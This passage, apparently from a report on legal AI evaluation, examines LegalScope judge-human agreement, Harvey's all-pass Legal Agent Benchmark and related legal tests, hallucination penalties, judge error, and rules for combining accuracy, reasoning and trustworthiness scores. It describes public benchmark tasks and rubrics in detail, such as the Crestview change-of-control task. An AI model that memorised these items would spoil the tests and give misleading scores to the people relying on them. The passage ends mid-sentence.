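The first row is the best evidence that a gain on exams can fail to carry over to cases, because both kinds of marker found a large gain on exams and almost none on cases. In the second row, the exam gain disappeared when people did the marking, so there may have been no real gain to carry over. The third row suggests the opposite problem, a large gain on cases that did not appear on exams, but the lawyers found only a small one. These pairs also differ in more than one way, so they cannot show what caused any of the changes.

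### How far to trust the LegalScope case scores

The model judge's scores correlated strongly with the human reviewers' scores on exam answers (0.910), but only weakly with the lawyers' scores on case answers (0.312). Averaging each model's scores before comparing them raised the case-answer correlation to 0.703, but the rank correlation was still only 0.459. Even the order of the models on real cases therefore depends a good deal on whether the model judge or the lawyers mark the answers.

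Disagreement among the lawyers does not seem to explain all of this, because their average scores for the 28 entries correlated more strongly with each other (0.841) than with the judge's scores.

The judge, GPT-5.5, was also one of the models tested. It ranked the two GPT-5.5 entries first and second on the cases, with scores of 92.8 and 91.0. The lawyers gave them 77.9 and 79.6 on their ten prompts and preferred several other models. On those same prompts, the judge gave GPT-5.4 Mini 15 points more than the lawyers did and Gemini 3 Flash almost 12 points fewer. Han and colleagues hid the models' names from the judge, but accept that it may still have favoured its own writing style.

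The objection about general ability still stands using only the human scores, but it has less support. The correlation between exam and case scores is then about 0.70, or about 0.56 without LLaMA 3.1 8B. Each model's case score comes from only ten answers, marked by two lawyers, so chance alone could hide a closer relationship. This sample is too small to settle the question.

In an appendix, Han and colleagues examined whether the common ability is a general one. For 14 of the models, they compared scores on legal cases with public scores on C-Eval, a Chinese test of general knowledge. The Pearson correlation was 0.808, but the rank correlation was 0.074, and removing LLaMA 3.1 8B changed the Pearson correlation to −0.522. For the Chinese legal exam questions, the same removal lowered the correlation with legal cases only from 0.831 to 0.616. This suggests that legal exams measure something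 relevant to legal cases beyond general ability. But Han and colleagues call the check exploratory, and some of the matches between models and public scores were approximate.

The two parts of LegalScope differ in language, legal system, format and type of work, so a low correlation between their scores would not show that case analysis needs special abilities. The exam questions may be in the models' training data. The case prompts are short summaries, so they don't test whether a model can reconcile conflicting evidence across a full file. Success on them therefore doesn't show that a model can handle a client's matter.

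### Ranking models and counting their failures

Even a perfect correlation between exam scores and case scores would show only how the models rank. If every model's case score fell by 40 points, the correlation would not change, but many models would become unfit for use. A firm deciding whether to use any model without supervision needs to know the models' failure rates as well as their ranking.

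Scores on cases can depend heavily on the rubric. Han and colleagues tried three versions of their case rubric, and the same 200 answers averaged 76.8 under the first, 56.3 under the second and 71.3 under the third. One of the lawyers gave those answers 75.5. The similar overall averages of 72.6 on exams and 73.0 on cases therefore do not show that models handle cases as well as exams. In LEXRUBRIC, Chen and colleagues found that most of the strong models did worse on consultations, where users' accounts are longer and more varied, than on exam questions.

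General ability does not determine the failure rate either, because it explains differences between models, not which matters a single model gets wrong. The usual statistical model gives each language model an ability and each question a difficulty, and assumes that once these are known, success on one question does not affect the chance of success on another. A language model that passes each of three steps 90% of the time would then pass all three 72.9% of the time, or more often if a matter that is hard at one step tends to be hard at the others. Hardy and colleagues found that scores on some questions were still linked after accounting for ability, so independence isn't a safe assumption. Only a test that scores all the steps on the same matter can show how much the failures overlap.

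LegalScope offers a rare measurement of this in law, because the judge gave three marks to each of 7,728 case answers.

| Case answers | Share (%) |
|---|---|
| Full marks for relevance of the cited law | 14.7 |
| Full marks for keeping to the assigned side and facts | 48.9 |
| Full marks for validity of the argument | 24.7 |
| Full marks on all three, if independent | 1.8 |
| Full marks on all three, actual | 8.5 |
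| Full marks on all three, highest possible | 14.7 |

Failures overlapped heavily, so multiplying the three separate scores would have understated joint success almost fivefold. Taking the lowest score would have overstated it by nearly three quarters. Part of the overlap comes from combining strong and weak models, and part may come from the judge's general impression of an answer affecting all three marks. The 8.5% is also uncertain because the judge and the lawyers differed so widely on individual answers.

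A firm could still use exams to reduce the amount of case work that lawyers have to mark. Lawyers could mark the case work of a few models, and the firm could work out how case scores relate to exam scores and then predict the other models' case scores from their exams. LegalScope's automatic scores give a rough idea of how precise these predictions would be. A straight line fitted to the 28 entries typically misses a model's actual case score by about seven points. If the line predicted 80 for a new model, its case score could easily be 70 or 90, and the firm would still have to find out how often the model's advice contained a serious mistake.

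## Tests that require a complete piece of legal work

The direct way to find out how often a model makes a serious mistake is to give it a whole assignment and mark the result. Harvey, which sells AI software to law firms, released such a test, the Legal Agent Benchmark (LAB), in May 2026. Three other companies now run it on leading models, which score far lower on it than on exam questions and short tasks.

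### How the Legal Agent Benchmark works

*Open-Sourcing Harvey's Long Horizon Legal Agent Benchmark* (Grupen, Pereyra and Pereyra, 2026) presents tasks modelled on assignments from a partner to an associate at a large law firm. The agent receives an instruction of about fifty words and a folder of client documents, not all of them relevant, and must hand in a finished product, such as a memo or a marked-up contract. Harvey started from real client matters and broke them into the jobs that a partner would delegate.

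The first version had more than 1,200 tasks in 24 practice areas. A Stanford course project, *CS224R Final Writeup*, counts 1,251 tasks and 74,990 criteria, or about 60 per task. Mercor's *Harvey LAB* reports 1,749 tasks in the public set after later additions. Harvey also keeps 120 tasks private so developers cannot train on them.

A task counts as passed only if the work meets every criterion. Grupen and colleagues argue that a takeover report that finds eight of ten risks is not 80% useful, because a missed risk could change the price or come to light after the sale.

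### One task, from the folder to the mark

One public task concerns the purchase of a fictional company, Crestview Software Solutions, for $458 million. Many contracts have a change-of-control clause, which gives the other party rights, often including the right to cancel, if the company gets a new owner. The buyer's lawyers need to know which of Crestview's contracts are at risk.

The task's public page, *Analyze Change of Control Provisions Across Target's Material Contracts*, gives the full instruction. The agent must review the contracts and an internal memo for clauses on change of control and assignment, then write "a comprehensive deal team report" as a Word file with a specified filename. The agent has to work out which of the folder's 19 Word documents matter. They include two credit agreements, two memos about the deal, an extract from an annual report and a deferred compensation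 plan.

Harvey planted nine legal issues in the documents. The rubric has 57 yes-or-no criteria, four to nine for each issue, covering the facts, the severity of the risk, the money at stake and the recommended action. An easy criterion is whether the report identifies that one licence stops being exclusive after a change of control. Harder ones require the report to give the total financial exposure, put the consents and waivers the buyer needs on a single timeline, and reconcile definitions that differ between contracts.

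A model judge then marks each criterion as met or not met. A report that meets every criterion except the one for a timeline passes 56 of 57, or 98.2%, but the task scores zero.

The instruction does not mention a total or a timeline. The internal memo may include a request for them, and a good associate might supply them anyway. But unlike an associate, the agent cannot ask the partner when it is unsure.

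### 96% of the criteria and 27% of the tasks

Vals AI ran 44 models on the 120 private tasks for *HLAB-Vals-1.1* (2026) and published the results on 19 November. Two model judges, GPT 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, marked every task separately, and the score is the average of their pass rates. Google's Gemini 4 Argon came first, passing 27.1% of the tasks and meeting 96.3% of the criteria.

Both figures can be true because the rubrics are long. Artificial Analysis, a benchmarking firm that also runs Harvey's private set, reports that its rubrics have 44 to 90 criteria, with a median of 55. If a model had a 96.3% chance of meeting each criterion, regardless of the others, its chance of passing a 55-criterion task would be 0.963⁵⁵, or about 13%. At the public set's average of 60 criteria, it would be about 10%. Argon passed at least twice that share of tasks, so the criteria it failed must be concentrated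 in some tasks.

| Model | Criteria met (%) | Tasks passed (%) | Tasks passed if failures were independent (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 96.3 | 27.1 | 13 |
| Wonder Full | 96.1 | 23.3 | 11 |
| Muse Ember | 95.5 | 25.0 | 8 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 94.8 | 17.5 | 5 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 94.6 | 16.3 | 5 |

Clustering is to be expected from the way Harvey writes rubrics, because an agent that never opens the right contract fails all the criteria on that issue. Some tasks are also harder than others.

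A small gain in criteria met brings a large gain in tasks passed. Argon leads GPT-6.2 Astra by only 1.7 points on criteria but by almost 11 points on tasks. The models still have far to go, because if failures were independent, a model would have to meet about 99.8% of the criteria to pass 90% of 55-criterion tasks.

On a task with 55 criteria, Argon misses about two on average, or nearly three when it fails the task. That makes for a good draft, but the supervising lawyer can't tell from the score which criteria Argon missed, and may have to reread the documents to find an omission.

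Scores have risen quickly. *Initial Results on Legal Agent Benchmark* (Grupen, Pereyra and Pereyra, 2026), published in late May, reported Harvey's first results, with Claude Opus 4.7 in the lead at 7.1%. In July, *Announcing Harvey LAB-AA* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) ranked Claude Fable 5 first with 14.2%, and 13 of the 28 models passed nothing. The test conditions changed between these runs, so the rise to 27% measures progress only roughly. On a single leaderboard from Mercor, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 8.7% and Claude Opus 5 scored 17.8%.

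### Does LegalBench predict the ranking?

Vals AI runs both LegalBench (Guha and colleagues), a set of short tasks, and LAB, which tests complete work, so its results can show whether models' rankings on short tasks predict their rankings on complete work. Eleven models appear under the same names on its LegalBench board of 13 October and its LAB board of 19 November.

| Model | LegalBench (%) | LAB tasks passed (%) | Rank on LegalBench | Rank on LAB |
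|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 88.30 | 27.08 | 1 | 1 |
| Wonder Full | 87.42 | 23.33 | 2 | 2 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 86.99 | 12.08 | 3 | 6 |
| Kimi K3 | 86.21 | 12.92 | 4 | 5 |
| GLM 5.3 | 84.84 | 14.58 | 5 | 4 |
| Grok 4.7 | 84.39 | 18.33 | 6 | 3 |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | 83.93 | 10.42 | 7 | 8 |
| Hy4 Preview | 83.76 | 8.75 | 8 | 9 |
| Inkling Small | 82.99 | 2.92 | 9 | 11 |
| Inkling | 82.95 | 3.75 | 10 | 10 |
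| DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 | 82.36 | 10.83 | 11 | 7 |

The squared rank differences add up to 42, so the rank correlation is 1 − 6 × 42 / (11 × 120), or about 0.81. LegalBench therefore ranks these models quite well, which supports the defenders of short tests.

A model's LegalBench score is a weak guide to how often it will complete a whole piece of legal work. The eleven models are within six points of each other on LegalBench, while their LAB scores range from 3% to 27%. Gemini 3.8 Flash and Wonder Full are less than half a point apart on LegalBench, but Wonder Full passed nearly twice as many LAB tasks.

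The sample of eleven models is also very small. The 95% interval for the correlation runs from roughly 0.4 to 0.95, and the correlation falls to about 0.54 without the top two and bottom two models. The sample leaves out Claude Fable 5 and 5.1, which rank first and second on LegalBench, because neither is on the LAB board.

### Legal research with an open library

LAB gives the agent a closed folder, but in *Legal Research Bench* (Drozdov, Chen and colleagues, 2026), another test from Vals AI, the agent has to find the law itself. Fifteen practising attorneys wrote and reviewed its 413 questions about US law, which took about four attorney-hours each. In a public sample question, a haulage company has leased two refrigerated trailers whose compressors fail, and the manufacturer then goes bankrupt. The company wants to know whether it can stop paying the lessor. The answer depends on special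 rules for finance leases.

The agent can search the web and a database of court opinions for up to three hours. Its answer counts only if it meets every criterion and every web address it cites is valid. Claude Opus 4.8, the best of 13 models in the original experiment, earned 85.4% of the weighted marks but got only 42.9% of the questions fully right. Without search tools it got 8.7%, so its advantage came from finding and reading sources rather than from remembered law.

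Models passed 20.4% of the questions that required them to reconcile several conflicting authorities and 29.9% of the others, and every model did worse on the first kind. More searching did not reliably help. Kimi K2.6 made 112 tool calls per question and passed 15.5% of the questions, while Claude Opus 4.8 made 29 calls per question.

By 5 November, Vals AI's *Legal Research Bench* (2026) had scored 91 models on 208 private questions. Gemini 4 Carbon led with 55.77%, and three models tied for second with 55.29%, one question fewer. The rankings differed on LAB, where Gemini 4 Carbon was tenth. Claude Opus 5.5 was eighth on *Legal Research Bench* and 29th on LAB, and Muse Spark Open was 40th on *Legal Research Bench* and third on LAB.

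Calculating from the two boards gives a rank correlation of about 0.66 across the 35 models they share, but about 0.91 across the eleven models in the table above. Rankings from different tests happen to be unusually similar for those eleven, so the 0.81 for LegalBench is probably too high as well.

A firm that wants help with research and a firm that wants takeover reports could therefore reasonably choose different models, even though both tests require complete work and mark it all-or-nothing.

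### Help for people without a lawyer

Neither test covers people like Sadnan Khan, who had a problem but no lawyer. *AI Legal Benchmark Finds Local Referrals Lag Behind Legal Explanations* (EconoTimes, 2026) describes an evaluation of such cases that Vals AI and NextLadder Ventures published in November 2026. They tested 23 models on 252 scenarios under the laws of six US states. GPT-5 played the person seeking help, the model under test could ask questions and search the web, and an automated evaluator graded the conversation against rubrics from legal-aid experts.

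The models met 78% to 87% of the criteria for explaining the law, but only 30% to 50% of those for naming a specific service, such as a local legal-aid office. Most relied on national directories, which can leave users to work out which office serves their area. Qwen 3.8 Max had the highest overall score, 76.37%, but the next two models were within the margin of error. No model reached 80%, the threshold Vals AI had set for a dependable first contact.

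The threshold is more lenient than all-pass marking, since a model could meet 80% of the criteria and still leave out a filing deadline in every conversation. But an explanation without a referral may be better than no help at all, which is the alternative for many users. EconoTimes cites a 2022 Legal Services Corporation study that found low-income Americans got no help or inadequate help with 92% of their substantial civil legal problems.

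NextLadder also has a financial interest in Vals AI, which ran the test. Sacra's *Vals AI* lists Next Ladder Ventures among the investors in the company's August 2026 funding round.

### A vendor's idea of good work

Harvey has a larger interest in LAB, since it sells legal agents to law firms. LawNext's Bob Ambrogi, a lawyer and journalist, points out that the tasks and rubrics reflect Harvey's choices about what good legal work looks like. Harvey also trains its own model on tasks with the same structure, using rubric scores as a reward, so it is preparing the model for a benchmark that it designed. Its early conclusion that no single model suits all legal work also serves its commercial interests.

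Defenders can reply that anyone may download the public tasks, rubrics and software and look for bias. Vals AI, Artificial Analysis and Mercor also run the test themselves, so Harvey does not control the rankings. This is a good answer to the suspicion that Harvey favours particular models, but a weaker one to Ambrogi's criticism, because the outside companies still use Harvey's tasks and criteria. Those tasks are based on the work of large law firms, so they show little about how well a model would help tenants or dismissed workers.

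### Whether the pass mark is too strict

In practice, a partner returns a draft with comments and the associate corrects it. A report that omits one severity rating takes a minute to fix, but under all-pass marking it scores the same as a blank page. Some of LAB's criteria concern formatting and severity, and two competent partners might disagree about these.

Drozdov and colleagues tried to avoid this problem by including only criteria that a correct answer must meet. About 41% of the failures they recorded involved a criterion of the highest weight, which is reserved for points such as the central legal conclusion. The remaining failures often concerned a required statute or rule. The strict mark therefore mostly reflected real gaps in legal research, but the same may not be true of LAB, whose rubrics are about six times as long.

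Harvey's first results don't include a pass rate for associates, which would make a useful human baseline. Lawyers might do badly, since they seem to have lost marks for short answers in Vals AI's 2025 study of research tools, and brevity would lower their scores far more under a rule that requires meeting all of 55 criteria.

Artificial Analysis also reports how many tasks a model passes if one or two missed criteria are allowed. A firm could use these figures to estimate how many drafts need only light correction, though missing even one criterion can be a serious flaw.

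### The software around the model

An agent's score depends on the program that gives it files, runs its commands and collects its work. According to Vals AI's list of repairs, the judges in an earlier version could not see tracked changes in Word files, so they could not tell what an agent had inserted or deleted in a contract. Work saved to certain folders never reached the judges. Harvey also removed 17 criteria that no answer could have met. Under all-pass marking, one such criterion makes a task impossible to pass, so this may have affected up to 17 of the 120 tasks.

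Artificial Analysis' *Harvey LAB-AA v1.1 Benchmark* uses different software and three judges, and it adds a rule that a task scores zero if the finished work contains a material hallucination, meaning a false statement about the matter that would mislead the reader. A checker compares the work with the client's documents to find these statements. The ranking of the models changes a great deal.

| Model | Vals AI, tasks passed (%) | Artificial Analysis, score (%) | Material hallucinations per task |
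|---|---|---|---|
| Wonder | 23.8 | 10.0 | 0.89 |
| Wonder Full | 23.3 | 13.1 | 0.62 |
| Qwen 4 Max | 21.3 | 9.4 | 0.36 |
| Grok 4.7 | 18.3 | 9.4 | 0.74 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 16.3 | 15.0 | 0.06 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 7.1 | 8.6 | 0.03 |

The table gives each model's highest score from Artificial Analysis, and the two companies may have used different reasoning settings, but the pattern fits the new rule. The models that invented the most lost about half their scores or more, while OpenAI's two models, which invented very little, scored about the same on both leaderboards.

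This exposes a weakness in rubrics generally, not only LAB's. A rubric lists what a document must contain and usually has no criterion that catches an unanticipated false statement. On this board, Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 met 96.0% of the criteria, the most of any listed model, but averaged 1.68 material hallucinations per task. A rubric could also have missed the invented witnesses in Stephen Aarons's brief.

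The check does not cover legal correctness, so an invented precedent would pass. The checker is also an OpenAI model, as are the models with the fewest flagged hallucinations, so lawyers should confirm a sample of its findings before a firm relies on this ranking.

### Judges that make mistakes

Small errors by a model judge matter more under all-pass marking. Suppose a judge wrongly fails 1% of the criteria that a report meets. A perfect report on a 55-criterion task would then pass only about 58% of the time (0.99⁵⁵).

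The best evidence for model judges comes from Legal Research Bench, in which three attorneys and GPT-5.4 marked 341 criteria from 45 answers. GPT-5.4 agreed with the attorneys' majority verdict on 87.4% of the criteria, compared with an average of 83.4% for individual attorneys. On whether a whole answer passed, agreement was 86.7% for the model and 87.9% for the attorneys. A model judge can therefore replace one attorney on rubrics of about nine criteria.

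LAB's much longer rubrics need a separate check. Artificial Analysis compared its first LAB judge with a panel of leading models, but that comparison could miss errors the models share. The judges failed Gemini 4 Argon on 3.7% of the criteria. If all of those verdicts were wrong, every report was perfect, even though the published pass rate is 27%. That is very unlikely, but lawyers would have to re-mark a sample to establish how much of the 73% failure rate comes from judging errors.

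### Repeat runs and fairness

Drozdov and colleagues ran each model once per question and acknowledge that their figures do not show how much a model's results would vary between runs. Artificial Analysis also runs each LAB task once, so its leaderboard does not show whether a model would pass the same tasks every time or pass any given task only some of the time.

Cost is a weak reason for leaving out repeat runs. Running all 120 tasks again would cost about $1,270 with Gemini 4 Argon, at $10.55 per task, and about $14 with Muse Ember, at 12 cents per task, excluding marking. LAB could adopt the rule that Artificial Analysis already uses for one of its data-analysis tests, which scores a model by the share of questions it answers correctly in all five attempts.

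Testing fairness would take more work, because somebody would have to write altered versions of the tasks, as JudiFair did with criminal judgments. Takeover reports rarely depend on anybody's sex or religion, but employment, family and immigration matters offer many more chances for bias, as do the conversations in the civil legal-help test.

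## Combining accuracy, reasoning and trustworthiness in one assessment

A test that grades a complete piece of work, such as a takeover report, against dozens of criteria can still fail to detect that a model gives women worse advice than men. To judge a model on accuracy, reasoning and trustworthiness together, a tester has to combine scores from several tests or design one test that covers all three. Hu and colleagues call for this kind of integration but leave it to later researchers, and their survey contains no integrated test or rule for combining scores. It discusses one suite each for output accuracy (LexEval), legal reasoning (LegalBench) and trustworthiness (JudiFair).

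### Three scores without a common scale

A model's results on those three suites can't be averaged directly because the suites use different units. LexEval and LegalBench mostly report the percentage of right answers. JudiFair reports how often the model's sentence changes, how many of 65 labels show bias and how many months separate the model's sentence from the court's. Lower is better on all three JudiFair measures. To turn JudiFair's results into a score between 0 and 1, a tester has to choose a measure, and that choice can determine which model ranks first.

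The definition of trustworthiness can change which model scores higher. If it is 1 minus JudiFair's inconsistency, GLM 4 scores 0.86 and LFM 40B scores 0.41. If it is the share of labels without bias, GLM 4 scores 0.58 and LFM 40B scores 0.82.

A single study can use metrics that differ in scale and direction. *Evaluating the Limits of Large Language Models in Multilingual Legal Reasoning* (Ioannou, Shiamishis and colleagues, 2025) tested four models on seven datasets and defined 19 metrics. Most range from 0 to 1, and higher is better. Shannon entropy, used here to measure how much a model's answers vary, can exceed 1, and lower is better.

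A common fix is min–max scaling, which sets the worst model's score to 0 and the best model's to 1. The scaled scores then depend on which models the tester included. Scores of 0.80, 0.82 and 0.84 become 0, 0.5 and 1. If the tester adds a weak model that scores 0.40, the same three become 0.91, 0.95 and 1, so a raw difference of 0.02 shrinks from 0.5 to less than 0.05 after scaling.

The published results also cover different models. The first LexEval and LegalBench results include GPT-4, a 2023 model, while JudiFair's cover models released from January 2024 on. This is the easiest obstacle to remove, because a tester can run one model on all three suites.

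The legal systems are harder to reconcile. LexEval and JudiFair use Chinese law, while LegalBench uses mostly American law. Averaging the three would mix knowledge of Chinese law, the reading of American contracts and fairness in Chinese sentencing, a combination that no single job requires. A good score on one country's law may not carry over to another's. Chen and colleagues warn that LEXRUBRIC, their Chinese benchmark, may disadvantage models that are strong in other legal systems.

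Tasks with the same name can differ between countries. *Multi-Legal-Bench* (Ovcharov, 2026) tested nine models on the same kinds of task, using court decisions from France, the Netherlands, Poland, the Czech Republic and Lithuania. To name the type of court, models chose from three options for France and six for Poland. In the outcome prediction task, 93% of the French cases came from the Cour de cassation. That court reviews how lower courts applied the law and does not reconsider the facts, so predicting its decisions from the facts is a different task from predicting a trial court's.

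Ovcharov therefore compares countries with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance:

κ = (accuracy − accuracy expected by chance) / (1 − accuracy expected by chance)

An accuracy of 70% gives a kappa of 0.40 when there are two equally common answers and 0.64 when there are six. Kappa corrects for the number of options, but it does not make different legal tasks equivalent.

The best model appeared to depend on the legal system partly because of a flaw in the test. One model beat all the others in only two of the twelve combinations of country and task. Qwen3 235B won one and Mistral Large 3 won the other. But many of the documents contained the answer in plain words, such as the name of the court. When Ovcharov masked those words, Claude Sonnet 5 came first in both combinations.

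### Rules for turning three scores into one

Suppose that somebody has solved these problems and has three comparable scores for each of three imaginary models.

| | Accuracy | Reasoning | Trustworthiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.45 |
| Model B | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.73 |
| Model C | 0.62 | 0.60 | 0.90 |

These are the usual aggregation rules for n scores x₁ to xₙ:

- Arithmetic mean: (x₁ + x₂ + … + xₙ) / n
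- Weighted mean: w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ, with weights that add up to 1
- Geometric mean: (x₁ × x₂ × … × xₙ)^(1/n)
- Harmonic mean: n / (1/x₁ + 1/x₂ + … + 1/xₙ)
- Minimum: the lowest of the scores
- Threshold: reject any model that scores below a set floor on a given dimension

| Rule | Model A | Model B | Model C | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 0.767 | 0.740 | 0.707 | A |
| Geometric mean | 0.727 | 0.740 | 0.694 | B |
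| Harmonic mean | 0.684 | 0.740 | 0.683 | B |
| Minimum | 0.45 | 0.73 | 0.60 | B |
| Trustworthiness of at least 0.8 | Rejected | Rejected | Accepted | C |

Each rule determines how far one quality can make up for another. The arithmetic mean counts a point the same for every quality, so Model A's high accuracy makes up for its low trustworthiness. The geometric and harmonic means give more weight to a point where the score is low. Because Model A's reasoning score is twice its trustworthiness score, one point of trustworthiness counts as much as two points of reasoning under the geometric mean and four under the harmonic mean. The minimum depends only on the lowest score, so improving Model A's reasoning would add nothing.

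A combined score weights each dimension by how much it matters. Suppose accuracy and reasoning equally share the weight not given to trustworthiness. Model A then ranks first if trustworthiness gets less than about 39% of the weight, Model B if it gets between 39% and 44%, and Model C if it gets more than 44%. Few testers could justify choosing 38% over 45%, but that choice determines whether Model A or Model C ranks first.

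Legal benchmarks already use several of these rules, though only to combine tasks. *LexGLUE* (2021) reports all three unweighted means of its seven F1 scores. The means rank its seven models in practically the same order because those models had similar strengths and weaknesses. The choice of mean matters for a model with one serious weakness, such as a simple word-counting classifier that scored 22.4 out of 100 on CaseHOLD but at least 62 on every other task. *LexGLUE* gives no means for this classifier, but calculating them puts it 9.6 points behind the general model BERT on the arithmetic mean and 21 points behind on the harmonic mean.

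In *LEXTREME*, Niklaus, Matoshi and colleagues (2023) combined 11 datasets in 24 languages. They calculated one score that weights every dataset equally and another that weights every language equally, then took the harmonic mean of the two. *MultiLegalPile* (2023), a paper on a collection of legal texts for training models, describes a similar calculation step by step. Only two of the 11 datasets include Latvian, so those two determine the whole Latvian score, which counts as much as any other language's. Averaging in stages like this gives datasets weights that nobody chose directly.

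In PLawBench, Shi and colleagues weight consultations, case analyses and drafting in the ratio 2:5:3 and say this reflects the number of questions in each category. But 750 of the 850 questions are case analyses, and weighting by the question counts changes the models' ranking.

| Model | Score with weights 2:5:3 | Rank | Score weighted by question count | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 69.7 | 1 | 67.4 | 3 |
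| GPT-5 | 67.8 | 2 | 64.3 | 8 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 66.5 | 3 | 67.8 | 1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 65.9 | 5 | 67.4 | 2 |

The 2:5:3 weights may still be better, since consultations and drafting would otherwise hardly count. But this depends on a judgment about how important each kind of work is, and the number of questions does not support that judgment.

GPT-5.2's first place also depends on a figure that looks like a misprint. The drafting score is the average of a model's scores on claimants' and defendants' documents. The published figures match this average for the other 23 models, but GPT-5.2's two scores average 60.8 and its published drafting score is 68.6. If 60.8 is right, GPT-5.2's total is about 67.4 and GPT-5 comes first.

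### Floors instead of averages

Hu and colleagues' view that bias or fragility can make an otherwise sound model unfit for use supports setting a minimum score, though they state no rule for combining scores. An arithmetic mean conflicts with this view because it lets high scores on two dimensions make up for a low score on the third.

Rabanser and colleagues apply similar reasoning in their study of AI agents. Their overall reliability score is the plain average of consistency, predictability and robustness. They leave safety out and treat any decline in it as a separate, hard constraint, because severe harm is rare and an average hides rare events. Suppose an agent scores 0.80 on each of these three dimensions. If safety counted equally, the agent's average would be 0.85 with perfect safety and 0.8475 if it did the most severe kind of harm in one task in a hundred, a difference hardly anybody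 would notice.

Their safety score, which is 1 minus the frequency of breaches times their average severity, has the same weakness on a smaller scale. An agent that does the most severe harm in 1% of tasks scores 0.99, and so does one that breaks a minor rule (severity 0.25) in 4% of tasks. A law firm would much prefer the second agent, so it needs to see frequency and severity separately.

Floors can also reject every model, whereas an average always ranks some model first, even if all the candidates are bad. In the example, a floor of 0.7 on every dimension leaves only Model B, and raising it to 0.8 leaves none. A floor on only one dimension is risky. The trustworthiness floor of 0.8 selects Model C, which scores only 0.60 on reasoning.

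The main objection to floors is that a model scoring 0.79 fails and one scoring 0.80 passes, although the difference may be due to luck. With 300 test items, the margin of error around a score of 0.80 is about plus or minus 4.5 points. A cautious buyer can require the lower end of that margin to be above the floor, so a model would need a score of about 0.85 to pass.

Minimum standards for rare, severe failures take far more evidence to test. A model that discloses clients' secrets in 1% of matters has about a 5% chance of completing 300 test matters without a disclosure (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.049). A tester therefore needs about 300 clean results to claim, at about 95% confidence, that the rate is below 1%. Rabanser and colleagues cite an industrial safety standard that limits the probability of dangerous failure to below one in 100,000. Supporting that claim with the same confidence would take about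 300,000 clean results.

Someone also has to set minimum scores. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that organisations require them before an agent leaves a pilot, and raise them as the agent's autonomy increases. A tool whose drafts a lawyer always reviews could then have lower minimums than a chatbot that advises tenants directly.

### Voting among the dimensions

If the scores cannot be converted to a common unit, a tester can ignore them and use only each model's rank on each dimension. Combining these rankings is like combining voters' ranked ballots, a problem in social choice theory, which studies how groups turn individual preferences into one decision.

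A majority vote among metrics may not produce a ranking. *Beyond Arrow* (Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with three metrics on a test of formal logic.

| Metric | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | GPT-4 | Qwen1.5 | GPT-3.5 |
| Speed | Qwen1.5 | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
| Short answers | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Qwen1.5 |

Two of the three metrics rank GPT-4 above Qwen1.5, two rank Qwen1.5 above GPT-3.5, and two rank GPT-3.5 above GPT-4, so the majority rankings form a cycle. Gordienko and colleagues found such cycles among 23 models in 51 of the 57 subjects of a general-knowledge benchmark.

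Average ranks avoid cycles but are unstable, because adding poor models can change the winner. Models A, B and C rank first, second and third on accuracy and on reasoning, and third, second and first on trustworthiness. Their rank totals are 5, 6 and 7, so Model A wins. Two poor models then join the comparison. One scores 0.50 on accuracy and reasoning and 0.60 on trustworthiness, and the other scores 0.48, 0.48 and 0.55. Both score below the other three on accuracy and reasoning but above Model A on trustworthiness, where A falls from third to fifth. Its total rises to 7, and Model B wins with 6. A buyer would switch from A to B although neither model has changed. Gordienko and colleagues found reversals of this kind in 44 of the 57 subjects.

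The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1950 that no rule for combining rankings can avoid all such problems. With at least two voters and at least three options, no rule can meet all of these conditions:

- It works for every possible set of individual rankings.
- It always produces a complete ranking without cycles.
- If every voter prefers one option to another, so does the result.
- The order of two options depends only on how the voters rank those two.
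- No single voter always decides the result.

Gordienko and colleagues respond that real metrics do not produce every possible set of rankings. They study conditions under which a majority vote works well. One is that the models can be put in a line so that each metric ranks one model highest and ranks the others lower the further they are from it on either side. This held for all 57 subjects in 1,426 of the 3,486 combinations of models and metrics they tested, or about 41%.

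Models A, B and C meet this condition when arranged in that order, with A ranked first on accuracy and reasoning and C ranked first on trustworthiness. The majority vote therefore has no cycle, and Model A beats each of the others by two votes to one. A vote without a cycle can still pick a model with a trustworthiness of 0.45, because rankings do not record how far behind the others it is.

Arrow's theorem does not rule out the means in the previous tables, because they use the size of the scores as well as their order. But those means require comparable units, which the published legal benchmarks do not have. The theorem also does not apply to floors, because they only sort models into acceptable and unacceptable.

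### One number or a profile

The best argument for a single number is that firms have to decide whether to buy a tool, and courts whether to let their judges use it. If the test maker does not combine the scores, the buyer will, probably without writing down the weights. Others can challenge a published formula, such as PLawBench's weights.

Leaving out an overall score also does not stop others from adding one. Niklaus and colleagues list LegalBench and FairLex as suites without an overall score, but Vals AI now ranks models on LegalBench by a single percentage.

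The case for a profile, meaning a separate score for each dimension, is that the right weights depend on the user. A lawyer who works on anonymised documents and checks every source might reasonably choose Model A. An advice line for dismissed workers should reject it, because the callers cannot check its answers. Developers also need the separate scores, because they cannot tell what to repair from a combined score of 0.74.

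Publishing a profile of separate scores is better than publishing a single total, because readers can calculate a total from the profile but not the reverse. A buyer can set minimum scores for the intended use, then rank the models that meet them by the quality that matters most. A single total does little harm when the same model wins under every reasonable way of combining the scores, as happened in *LexGLUE*. A test maker can check this by trying several ways before publishing a ranking.

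### Scoring the same cases on all three dimensions

None of these rules can show how often a model meets all three requirements in the same matter. To measure that, a tester has to mark each answer on all three. Researchers tried parts of this in 2026.

Liang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *When Accuracy Is Not Enough*, wrote 2,000 questions about renting a home in New South Wales and kept 300 of them for the final test. Two legal experts marked each answer on three dimensions:

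- Legal correctness, including whether the answer uses the right jurisdiction and recognises conditions that could change the result
- Evidence integrity, which means that the cited material exists, applies to this kind of tenancy and supports the claim
- Decision safety, which means that the system was right to answer, ask a question, decline or refer the user to someone else

They also listed seven hard failures, such as an invented citation, an unsupported deadline or a dangerous omission. Any of these makes the answer fail. The formula for one answer is:

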